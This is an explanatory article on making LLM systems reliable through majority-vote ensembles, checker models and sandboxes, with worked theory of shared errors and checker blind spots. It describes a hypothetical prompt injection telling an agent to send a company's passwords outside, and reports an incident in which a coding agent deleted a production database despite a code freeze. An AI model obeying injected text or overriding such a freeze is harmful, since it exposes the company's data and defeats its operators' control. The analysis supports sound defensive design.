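# Architectures for Reliability in LLM Systems: Ensembles, Checker Models and Sandboxed Models

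## The three architectures and the question they raise

A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text, including code. Developers now connect these models to tools that let them search files, run commands or send messages, and a model connected to tools is called an agent. Language models still make mistakes, so developers who want dependable results often build a larger system around the model to deal with its errors.

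Three designs are common. An ensemble combines the answers of several models, or several answers from one model, usually by majority vote. A checker model is a second model that accepts or rejects what the first one produces. A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by ordinary software, that limits what a model can read, do or reach. The generator is the model whose output the rest of the system votes on, checks or confines. All three designs raise the question of whether the generator's failures go away or turn up somewhere else in the system.

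### One coding agent, built three ways

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix how its billing program rounds invoices and delete some old test files. The agent works in the company's repository, the folder that holds the program's code and change history. It reads and edits files, installs packages (code that other people have published) and runs commands.

The agent may write a patch that rounds refunds incorrectly, delete a folder of customer records along with the test files, or try to install a package that does not exist. A stranger may also have used a comment on the project's public page to tell any agent that reads it to send the company's passwords to an outside address, and the agent may obey. In a prompt injection like this one, a model reads instructions hidden in data and follows them as if they came from the user.

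Each of these is a failure mode, a distinct way a system goes wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard vocabulary of dependable computing, in which a system fails when the service it delivers deviates from correct service. This can happen because the system departs from its specification or because the specification doesn't properly describe what the system is for. A billing program that exactly follows a mistaken rounding rule in its specification has therefore also failed.

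In the ensemble version, three agents receive the same instructions and separate copies of the repository. Ordinary software then runs the three patched programs on the same invoices and keeps a patch whose results match those of at least one other. It compares results rather than text because the patches will differ in wording even if all three are right. If only one agent mishandles refunds, the other two programs' results will match, and the software will keep one of those two patches.

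In the checker version, one agent does the work and a second model reads the patch and each command before they take effect. The checker can make a false accept, which lets through something bad, such as the command that deletes customer records, or a false reject, which blocks something good. After a rejection, the agent may try again until an attempt passes, which is called resampling. Some checkers have a blind spot, a class of the agent's errors that they almost never catch. Resampling is risky with these checkers because the first attempt with such an error will almost always pass.

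A generator and its checker form a small cascade, a series of learned components that each pass on, filter or escalate what they receive. In a longer cascade, one agent might find the relevant files, another write the patch and a third review it. *VReAct*, a 2026 design for building verification into agents, is meant for long tasks like this, where an error in one unchecked intermediate result can affect every later step.

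In the sandbox version, the agent works alone on a copy of the repository, with no access to customer records and little or no network access. The sandbox doesn't make the agent more accurate, but if the agent runs the wrong deletion command, it destroys only a copy. The sandbox doesn't protect the company from the bad rounding patch, because the company wants to take the patch out of the sandbox and use it.

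People use the phrase "sandboxed model" for at least three arrangements, which protect against different things. The first limits what the model can do. For example, the operating system blocks any deletion outside a given folder, whatever the model writes. A prompt injection can still take over the agent, but the agent can only do what the boundary allows. The second limits the model's exposure to untrusted data. If the agent that runs commands never reads public comments, a stranger's comment cannot steer it, though it may still delete the wrong folder by mistake. In the third, the model only proposes actions, and safety depends on the person or separate program that decides whether to carry them out.

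*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which the distinction mattered. During a publicized trial of a coding platform, an agent deleted a live production database despite an explicit freeze on code changes. A snapshot made recovery possible. The vendor then separated development data from production data, improved its rollback and added a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot act. Separating the data limits what the agent can do, and the planning mode makes its output a proposal. Neither change would stop untrusted text containing a prompt injection from reaching the agent.

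### Random errors and repeated errors

Voting and checking work best on scattered errors. Language models make such errors, but they also make the same error repeatedly.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of each. Asked three times for Kalai's birthday, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates. Training fits a model to the patterns in its text, and birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned the date can only guess. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though there is only one. Two other companies' assistants did about as badly. Counting letters does follow a rule, but the model has learned it poorly, and more attempts do not help. A vote would reveal that the birthdays are guesses, because no date has a majority, but it would return a wrong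 letter count with apparent confidence.

Later stages of training do not necessarily fix this. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so tuning a model to score well encourages guessing.

Models from different companies also repeat the same errors. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected nearly 200,000 coding answers from five models that four companies released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked their package names against the live public registries. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the package mentions, depending on the model, referred to packages that did not exist. The models invented 2,282 names, 104 of which came from all five models. Those 104 are under 5 percent of the invented names but, by the study's counts, about 42 percent of the invented mentions.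 An attacker who registers a malicious package under one of these names could reach users of all five models.

Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials, some of which call a package by an informal name, and that they overapply the same naming conventions. The overlap count pools names across all prompts, so it does not show that the five models fail on the same request. Showing that would require the co-failure rate, the share of inputs on which every component is wrong at once. Still, 104 identical invented names make it hard to assume that models from different companies err independently.

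### Where the idea comes from

People were trying to get reliable results from unreliable parts long before language models. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann proposed feeding the same input to three identical machines and passing their outputs to a component that returns the majority. If each machine errs independently with probability η, and the majority component errs with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability at most ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). Machines that err 5 percent of the time then give a combined error of about 0.7 percent if the majority component is perfect, and about 1.7 percent if it errs once in a hundred. Von Neumann stated that the gain requires independent errors, and that a system with a single final component cannot be more reliable than that component. He got around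 the second limit by carrying every signal on a large bundle of lines, so that the result did not depend on any single component. Hardware engineers adopted the voting scheme as modular redundancy. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis applied it to software as N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions' outputs are put to a vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment contradicted the method's assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

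The same calculation is now applied to language models. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) argues that the error of a voting group falls exponentially as agents are added, and reports 3.4 defects per million with up to 13 agents, against 50,000 per million for one run of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. An exponential fall requires the agents' errors to be independent. If even 1 percent of tasks lead every agent to the same wrong answer, the error rate cannot drop below 1 percent, however many agents vote. One measure of this loss is the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent voters that would carry the same information as the correlated panel.

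### When a failure counts as removed

An architecture removes a failure mode if the system as a whole fails less. It relocates the failure mode if the failures reappear in another component, another class of input or another type of error. An architecture can also do both, removing some failures and relocating others.

A company can test which has happened by running the generator alone and the full system on the same tasks, in the mix expected in use, and counting every bad outcome from both. Suppose the coding agent alone ships 50 bad patches in 1,000 tasks. With a checker it ships 10, but the checker also blocks 45 good ones, so total failures rise from 50 to 55. The company may accept that, since a blocked patch usually does less harm than a wrong invoice, but it has to decide how to weigh the two before the test, because otherwise it could count almost any result as an improvement.

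The benefit of a majority vote also depends on which single model it is compared with. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), three models read official web pages and extracted the hazard statements for chemical substances. On substances with several statements, the weakest model failed in 30 of 70 runs, the middle one in 7 of 69 and the best in none. A majority vote failed in one of 70. The vote was much more reliable than the weakest model, but a company that could have deployed the best model gained nothing from it. The runs covered only seven such substances, ten times each, so the difference between one failure and none is weak evidence that the best model is more reliable than the vote.

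### Where a failure can go

These architectures often move the reliability problem to one of six places: errors the models share, the checker, the opposite type of error, the specification, the configuration of the sandbox boundary, or the person who trusts the result.

A common-mode failure occurs when several components fail on the same input for a shared reason. For example, all three coding agents may round half a cent up where the company's accountants round it to the nearest even cent, so the vote unanimously returns the wrong patch. The shared reason can also be a mistake made earlier in the system. Tunctürk and colleagues observe that copies of the last agent cannot correct a mistake they all receive from the same earlier stage.

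A checker is another component that can fail, and so is the rule that combines an ensemble's votes. In the chemical example, a voting step that failed on 5 percent of inputs would, by the paper's calculation, largely cancel the ensemble's advantage over the middle model. Ghanem argues that independence is a property of a particular pair of generator and checker, so a model that catches one agent's bugs may miss another's. Replacing the learned checker with a mathematical proof checker helps a great deal, but *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) notes that even mature proof checkers have had bugs that let invalid proofs through.

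A system can avoid some wrong answers by not answering. An agent built to the *VReAct* design returns either an answer that has passed named checks or an explicit abstention. Abstaining is often better than giving a wrong answer, but the user still goes without an answer. In Churilov's data, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per package mentioned but the lowest per answer requested, mainly because it refused almost a third of the requests or returned no usable code for them.

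The problem can also move to the specification, where it is harder to see. Formal verification proves that code satisfies a specification, a precise written statement of what the code should do, and language models now write some of these statements. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) distinguishes whether the verifier accepts a proof from whether the specification captures what the user wanted. A condition that is true of every input is easy to satisfy but guarantees nothing. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested for cases where a model's specification let a verifier accept incorrect code. These cases were a small minority, but in many of them the model had copied the code's faulty behavior into the specification. For one group of programs, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 17 specifications with this flaw and 12 that were only too weak. In the billing example,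 a specification with this flaw would include the rounding bug, so the verifier would accept the faulty code.

A sandbox enforces the limits that someone configured, including the mistaken ones. If the copied repository contains a settings file with the live database password, and the network rules allow the connection, the agent can still reach the customer records. Using three voting agents does not help if they run in copies of the same sandbox, because each copy has the same mistake.

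Last, people may check less because a system already checks for them. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. A reviewer who sees "approved" before reading the patch is also a weaker safeguard than one who reads the patch first, because the reviewer's judgment then depends partly on the checker's.

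### What each kind of evidence can show

Most published figures for language models are average scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Tunctürk and colleagues object that two systems with the same average can behave very differently when the mix of inputs changes, as it usually does in real use. Other kinds of evidence have gaps too. For instance, the account of the 2025 database deletion shows that an agent can violate an explicit freeze, but not how often this happens, because it leaves out the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

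| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | What follows from stated assumptions, including limits that no added component can overcome | Whether real models meet the assumptions |
| Controlled experiments | The effect of one change, such as adding a checker, with the rest held fixed | Whether the effect holds for other tasks and newer models |
| Benchmarks | How many models or designs compare on the same tasks | Failure rates on a company's own mix of work, or against attackers who adapt |
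| Measurements of deployed products | How often a system blocks or allows things in real use | Errors that nobody noticed, unless someone audits a sample of what passed |
| Incident reports | That a failure mode exists, and the steps that led to it | How common it is |

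## Theory of voting: how shared errors limit an ensemble

### Voters that err independently

Suppose three models answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is independently wrong with probability p. The majority is wrong if exactly two models are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are wrong, which has probability p³. The sum is 3p² − 2p³, which is von Neumann's formula with a perfect majority component. If each model errs 10 percent of the time, the majority errs 2.8 percent of the time. With five models the majority's error rate is 0.86 percent, and with nine it is 0.09 percent.

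The Condorcet jury theorem, proved by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, concerns majority votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter chooses the correct answer with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is above one half, a larger panel is more likely to reach the correct answer, and its chance of doing so approaches 1 as it grows. If the probability is below one half, a larger panel is less likely to be correct, so a single voter is best.

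The way a system counts votes also affects its error rate. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) gives formulas for a single count of nine votes and for a hierarchy, in which three groups of three each take a majority vote and the majority of the groups decides. If each voter errs independently 10 percent of the time, the single count errs 0.09 percent of the time and the hierarchy 0.23 percent. The hierarchy errs more often because each group reports only its majority answer, which discards the margin of the vote. Two groups that are wrong by two votes to one can therefore overrule a third that is unanimously right, even though five of the nine voters had the correct answer.

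### Voters that share some errors

Now suppose that on 3 percent of questions all the models give the same wrong answer, perhaps because they learned it from the same tutorial. On the remaining questions they err independently, about 7.2 percent of the time, which keeps each model's overall error rate at 10 percent. A company that tested each model alone would see no difference from the independent case. The vote, however, always fails on the shared 3 percent, and it sometimes fails on the rest:

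0.03 + 0.97 × (3 × 0.072² − 2 × 0.072³) ≈ 0.044

Three voters therefore err about 4.4 percent of the time. Adding more voters removes the independent errors and leaves the shared ones.

| Number of voters | Error of the vote, all errors independent | Error of the vote, 3 points of each voter's 10 percent shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 3.3% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 3.02% |
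| Unlimited | 0% | 3% |

Shared errors also make a unanimous vote much weaker evidence. With nine independent voters, about one unanimous answer in 390 million would be wrong. With the shared errors, almost 6 percent of unanimous answers are wrong, which is nearly twice the panel's overall error rate. More than 99 percent of the panel's remaining errors are unanimous, so a company that asked a person to review only the split votes would miss nearly all of them.

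These figures depend on the assumption that a shared error makes every voter wrong. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* uses a more flexible model, in which each voter errs with some probability r in the shared-failure state. A large enough panel still gets these questions right if r is below one half, but adding voters makes failure more likely if r is above one half.

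### Inputs that are harder than others

In most tasks, some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. NASA was interested in voting among separately written programs for uses such as flight control. Eckhardt and Lee imagined all the programs that programmers might write for a task, and defined the difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), as the share of those programs that fail on it.

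Suppose a company picks two programs from this population at random, so that the choice of one has no influence on the choice of the other. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall rate of joint failure, average this over the inputs that the programs will meet in use, writing E for the average. The result is E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

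P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the product of the two programs' average failure rates, which would be the probability that both fail if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so even if two teams never communicate, their programs will on average fail together more often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that when one program fails on an unknown input, the input is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

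The effect can be large even when hard inputs are rare. If 1 percent of inputs have θ = 0.5 and the rest have θ = 0.005, an average program fails on 0.995 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about 0.01 percent of inputs. The actual figure is 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005², or about 0.25 percent, which is 25 times as high. When one program fails on an input, the other has about a one in four chance of failing on it too.

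The same method works for a majority vote, with the voting formula applied to each input separately and the results averaged. The average depends heavily on whether more or fewer than half of the programs fail on the hard inputs. In the table below, 1 percent of inputs are hard and θ is 0.005 on the rest.

| Share of programs that fail on a hard input | One program | Vote of three | Vote of nine | Unlimited voters |
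|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.90% | 0.36% | 0.27% | 0% |
| 50% | 1.00% | 0.51% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 60% | 1.10% | 0.66% | 0.73% | 1.00% |

As the panel grows, the vote stops failing on inputs with θ below one half and comes to fail every time on inputs with θ above one half. This is why a vote of three is better than a vote of nine in the bottom row. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in their own example, where the best number of programs was seven. They also constructed cases in which a vote is worse than a single program, though they considered one of these highly unlikely. They proved that voting reduces the average failure rate if no input causes more than half of the programs to fail.

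Even then, the independence formula can be far too optimistic. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no input causes more than 10 percent of the programs to fail, and an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, but the independence formula gives five. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent these distributions of difficulty because nobody had measured a real one.

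Littlewood and colleagues point out that θ is hard to measure because estimating it for one input would require many separately written programs. It is much easier to estimate for a language model, because anyone can run the same prompt a hundred times and count the wrong answers. Separate random samples from one model also fit the theory closely, because once the prompt is fixed, one sample has no influence on the next. Their errors are still correlated across prompts, since some prompts are harder than others. For the letter-counting question, for example, θ is probably close to 1.

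The theory gives averages over all the pairs or panels of programs that a company might pick. Any particular pair may fail on completely different inputs or on exactly the same ones. Littlewood and colleagues therefore conclude that a company cannot calculate a voting system's reliability from the reliability of its parts and has to measure the system itself.

### Deliberately different methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both programs come from the same population, so they find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended it to teams that must work in different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty, θ_A or θ_B, and

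P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance in the last term is positive if inputs that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. A negative covariance makes joint failures rarer than independence predicts. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood reached the same conclusion for redundant hardware whose chance of failure depends on its operating environment.

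In the earlier example, if a different 1 percent of inputs is hard for each method, the two programs fail together on about 0.0075 percent of inputs. The rate would be 0.01 percent if their failures were independent and 0.25 percent if they had the same hard inputs. The methods can share only one hard input in a hundred before joint failures exceed the independent rate. If they share half, joint failures are still about 13 times as common as they would be under independence.

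Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, describe the Eckhardt-Lee result as the worst case. If two methods are equally good overall and the difficulty of inputs varies equally for each, the worst case is that exactly the same inputs are hard for both. Using both methods is then no better or worse than using one method twice.

A different method may also be less accurate, however. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) splits the joint error of two models into the part expected if their errors were independent and the part due to correlation, and warns that reducing one can increase the other. For example, two models that each err 5 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.3 are wrong together about 1.7 percent of the time. Replacing one with a model that errs 20 percent of the time raises this to about 1.9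 percent, even if the correlation falls to 0.1.

The theory also gives less guidance on majority votes than on simpler systems where one working version is enough, such as a reactor that any one of several programs can shut down. Littlewood and Miller found the best way to allocate different methods among the versions for some of these simpler systems, but for a two-out-of-three vote they found no simple rule free of conditions that nobody can verify in practice.

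### How many votes a panel is worth

The effective number of votes is a common way to summarize shared errors. Each voter scores 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and φ is the average correlation between two voters' scores. φ is 0 if the voters err independently and 1 if they always err together.

The share of voters that are wrong changes from question to question. For k voters with the same error rate p, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. For n independent voters it is p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the Kish formula, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys:

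n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With φ = 0.25, three voters are equivalent to two independent ones, and nine are equivalent to three. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited panel is equivalent to only four. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families and found that they carried about as much information as two independent voters. The formula treats all pairs of voters as about equally correlated, so the average can hide a group of nearly identical voters.

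The correlation φ follows from the variation in difficulty. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a voting model in which each question has its own chance θ of a correct answer, with mean p across questions. The covariance between two votes equals the variance of θ, so φ = Var(θ)/(p(1 − p)). In the example where 1 percent of inputs defeat half of the programs, φ is about 0.25. If all inputs were equally hard, φ would be 0 and each vote would count as a full independent vote.

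Putting the effective number of votes into the formula for independent voters can give the wrong error rate. In the case with 3 percent shared errors, φ is about 0.28, so an unlimited panel has an effective size of about 3.6 votes. Yet that panel errs 3 percent of the time, slightly more often than three independent voters, who err 2.8 percent of the time. The Kish formula matches the spread of the votes, but the majority's error rate also depends on how often wrong votes outnumber right ones.

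### The co-failure ceiling

Some systems combine models without voting. A router, for instance, chooses which model should answer each question, and a cascade may start with a cheap model and escalate to a stronger one. Chen (2026) describes a limit that applies to all these systems in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, and credits it to earlier work by Ludmila Kuncheva.

Let β be the co-failure rate. When every member is wrong, any rule that always returns one member's answer must return a wrong answer. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 1 − β.

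The limit also caps how much an ensemble can improve on its best single model. If that model errs 8 percent of the time and β is 3 percent, no vote, router or cascade can raise accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. Gaining all 5 would require a rule that picks a correct answer whenever any member has one. The limit does not apply to a system that writes a new answer from the members' drafts, since that answer may be right even if every draft is wrong.

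A majority vote can fall well short of the ceiling. In the example where half of the programs fail on each hard input, all nine programs in a panel fail together on only about 0.002 percent of inputs, but their majority fails on 0.5 percent. Nearly every time the vote is wrong, at least one program had the right answer but was outvoted. A good enough checker could recover some of these answers if it did not err on the same inputs.

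The average pairwise correlation does not determine the ceiling. Chen proves this with two panels of three voters. The table below shows both panels on four equally likely questions.

| Question | Wrong voters in panel X | Wrong voters in panel Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both panels, each voter is wrong on half of the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as independence predicts, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the co-failure rate is zero in panel X and 25 percent in panel Y. A majority vote fails on 75 percent of questions in panel X and 25 percent in panel Y. Error rates and pairwise correlations alone therefore do not show which panel has the higher ceiling or the better vote. Eckhardt and Lee questioned in 1985 whether a single correlation figure could capture errors whose probability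 varies with the input.

Chen considers a panel whose members all fail together on a fixed share of inputs, and fits a standard statistical model to the panel's error rate and pairwise correlation. The model correctly estimates how often two members fail together. As the panel grows, the model's estimate of how often all members fail together falls toward zero, while the real rate stays at or above the fixed share.

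A company can avoid this by measuring β directly, giving all the models the same graded questions and counting those that every model misses. It should then read those questions, because a mistake in the answer key looks the same as an error that all the models share. According to the paper's companion page, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), an audit of Chen's own measurements traced all 17 apparent co-failures on one mathematics benchmark to evaluation errors, which do not affect the proof.

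### Which errors voting removes

Voting removes errors that vary at random between voters, on inputs that most voters get right. It suits a model that usually rounds an invoice correctly but occasionally drops a digit, because two other samples are unlikely to drop the same digit.

The gain is much smaller when the voters are only slightly better than chance. If each voter is wrong on a yes-or-no question with probability 0.1, a vote of five brings the error below 1 percent. If the probability is 0.4, it takes about 130 voters to do the same. Above 0.5, extra voters make the wrong answer more likely. A company with such inputs would do better to lower θ itself, for instance by clarifying an ambiguous specification or giving the model a tool that does the calculation.

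Voting can be worthwhile even when the voters are not fully independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found that majority votes among three agent-written programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million test inputs, even though the programs shared faults.

Voting can tolerate more wrong voters when a question has many possible answers than when it has only two. Suppose four of nine voters give the right answer and the other five each give a different wrong one. The right answer has no majority but is still the most common, so a system that returns the most common answer is correct. If nobody is right and the answers scatter, as the invented birthdays did, the system can decline to answer. Eckhardt and Lee counted declining as a failure too, because they assumed a critical system with no safe way to stop and no higher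 authority to take over.

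## Theory of checking: how shared blind spots limit a chain of checks

### One check with unlimited retries

A checker can keep a correct answer that a majority vote would have rejected, but the result then depends on how many wrong answers the checker also accepts.

Let p now stand for the probability that the generator's answer is right. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and falsely accepts a share f of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right with probability

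p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If a weak model is right 20 percent of the time, and a checker accepts every right answer and 10 percent of wrong ones, then out of 100 answers the checker accepts all 20 right ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones. So 20 of the 28 accepted answers, or 71 percent, are right.

Resampling makes the system more likely to return an answer, but it does not raise this figure. One attempt produces an accepted answer 28 percent of the time, and ten attempts do so 96 percent of the time, but every attempt draws from the same mix of right and wrong answers. A stronger model that is right 75 percent of the time without any checker therefore beats the weak model, however many attempts the weak model makes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes this ceiling and reports finding it in tests on code. In the example, the weak model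 could match the stronger one only with a checker that accepts at most 8 percent of wrong answers. To reach 95 percent accuracy, it would need a checker that accepts only about 1 percent of them.

False rejects lower the ceiling further. The general formula in *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) replaces p with pa in both places but leaves 1 − p unchanged, where a is the share of right answers that the checker accepts. If the checker above accepted only 80 percent of right answers, 16 right and 8 wrong answers would pass, so 67 percent of accepted answers would be right.

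Retries can also lower the accuracy of accepted answers, because the tasks that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values taken from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a coding benchmark. The model solves 58 percent of tasks with probability 0.87 and the rest with probability 0.13, and the checker falsely accepts a quarter of wrong answers. On the first attempt, 84 percent of accepted answers are right. By the second attempt, most of the remaining tasks are hard, and only 58 percent of newly accepted answers are right, falling to 42 percent on the third. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, even if further attempts are free.

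Retries also make a safety check more likely to let an unsafe action through. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a check that falsely accepts each unsafe action with probability 5 percent. If every action the generator proposes is unsafe and the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40 percent within ten attempts and 92 percent within fifty. The false-accept rate per attempt is therefore a poor measure of the risk per task unless the system also limits the number of attempts.

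The false-accept rate f also depends on the generator. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini check answers to school mathematics problems from generators of different sizes. It accepted 12 percent of the smallest generator's wrong answers and 55 percent of those from a generator 28 times as large. Rajput and colleagues suggest that stronger models make subtler errors. A company that upgrades its generator may therefore raise both p and f, and cannot reuse the false-accept rate it measured for the old one.

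### Several checks in series

If one check is too weak, one remedy is to require an answer to pass several. The effect is easiest to follow in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Aksu shows that a check multiplies the odds by a/f, where a is the share of right answers it accepts and f is the share of wrong ones. A checker that accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones therefore multiplies the odds by ten. The weak model starts with odds of 0.25. Three such checks raise the odds to 2.5, then 25, then 250, so the share of accepted answers that are right rises to 71, 96 and then 99.6 percent.

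This exponential growth requires the checks to err independently. In practice, a wrong answer that convinces a model once will probably convince it again, and may also convince other models trained on similar text. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out what happens to the chain in that case.

Han gives each wrong answer its own false-accept rate, α, just as Eckhardt and Lee gave each input its own difficulty. A wrong answer passes k checks with probability αᵏ, so the share of all wrong answers that pass is the average of αᵏ, or E[αᵏ]. If the checker accepts every right answer, an answer that passes all k checks is right with probability

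p / (p + (1 − p)E[αᵏ])

The independence formula uses (E[α])ᵏ instead, which is smaller whenever α varies. With two checks, the difference is exactly the variance of α.

In Han's main example, half of the generator's answers are right, and the checker accepts 30 percent of wrong answers on average. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. The table follows 1,000 wrong answers through the chain, with counts calculated from Han's formula.

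| Number of checks | Wrong answers left if checks are independent | Wrong answers left with correlation 0.3 | Accepted answers that are right, independent | Accepted answers that are right, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 90 | 153 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 27 | 95 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 49 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 0.006 | 18 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

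The first check removes the errors that are easy to spot. The remaining errors are more likely to get past the same checker again, so the second check passes 51 percent of them rather than 30 percent. Each check leaves a harder set of errors for the next, so the fifth passes 74 percent of the errors that reach it and the tenth passes 86 percent.

After five checks, the independence formula therefore understates the share of accepted answers that are wrong by a factor of 20, and after ten by a factor of about 3,000. With these values, it would take 37 checks to reach the accuracy that the formula predicts for five. The chain still helps, since ten checks cut the share of wrong answers from 23 percent to under 2 percent, but a company cannot predict a chain's accuracy by measuring one check and extrapolating.

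Han's tests use synthetic data, so they show that the method recovers a correlation Han put into the simulation, not that real checkers have a correlation of 0.3. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) does, however, fit a similar spread of false-accept rates to real checkers. The theory also assumes that the checks are repeated runs of one checker or come from a family of checkers with the same weaknesses. A chain of very different checkers would need a separate false-accept rate for each checker on each error.

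### The blind-spot ceiling

In the example above, every error has some chance of being caught, so accuracy approaches 100 percent, if slowly. Now suppose the checker never catches a share b of the generator's errors. Each additional check removes some of the other errors, and in the limit they all disappear, but the share b always remains. E[αᵏ] therefore falls toward b rather than zero, and accuracy approaches

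p / (p + (1 − p)b)

This is the formula for a single check with b in place of f, so an unlimited chain of checks is equivalent to one check that falsely accepts only the errors in the blind spot. If half of the answers are right at the start and b is 10 percent, the ceiling is 91 percent. The whole chain can improve the odds that an answer is right by at most a factor of 1/b, which is ten in this example.

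For the weak model that is right 20 percent of the time, the ceiling depends on why the checker falsely accepts 10 percent of errors. If it always accepts the same tenth of errors, further checks leave accuracy at 71 percent. If half of the false accepts are random lapses, b is 5 percent and more checks can raise accuracy to 83 percent. Distinguishing these cases requires more than one verdict per answer.

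A company can test a checker for shared blind spots by collecting wrong answers from its own generator and running the checker on each one several times. Han shows that two verdicts per error are enough to estimate the correlation. In one simulation with a true value of 0.30, two verdicts gave an estimate of 0.27. The ceiling is much harder to estimate. Han compares a checker that always accepts a tenth of the errors with one that accepts that tenth 97 percent of the time. The first has a ceiling of 91 percent and the second has none. Their records look nearly the same after five verdicts per error, and it took about fifty to tell them apart.

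The company has to test the checker on errors from the generator it will use, because a checker may easily catch invented mistakes and still miss the ones that generator tends to make.

If the correlation is high, Han recommends changing the kind of check rather than adding more of the same. A checker from another model family or a tool that runs the code may help. The blind spot of a mixed chain contains only the errors that every checker always misses. Suppose two checkers each have a 10 percent blind spot and half of the generator's answers are right. If the blind spots are identical, the ceiling stays at 91 percent. If they overlap only as much as chance predicts, 1 percent of errors lie in both and the ceiling rises to 99 percent. Using different methods improves voting in the same way, and in both cases the gain depends heavily on the overlap, which someone has to measure.

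### When another check does harm

Real checkers reject some right answers, such as correct code written in an unusual style. The analysis so far has assumed that they never do, but each check in a chain is another chance for a right answer to be rejected.

Strict checkers can reject many correct answers. Rajput and colleagues found that, on harder mathematics problems, a stronger checker, GPT-4.1, accepted only about 5 percent of wrong answers. But it rejected 46 percent of all answers when only 39 percent were wrong, which implies that it rejected roughly 15 percent of the correct ones.

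In a second example, Han keeps the same errors but assumes the checker accepts 67 percent of right answers on average, with some more likely to pass than others. The table starts with 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, and the counts again follow from Han's formulas.

| Number of checks | Right answers left | Wrong answers left | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 300 | 69.0% |
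| 3 | 330 | 95 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 181 | 49 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 55 | 18 | 75.1% |
| 20 | 10 | 6 | 62.3% |

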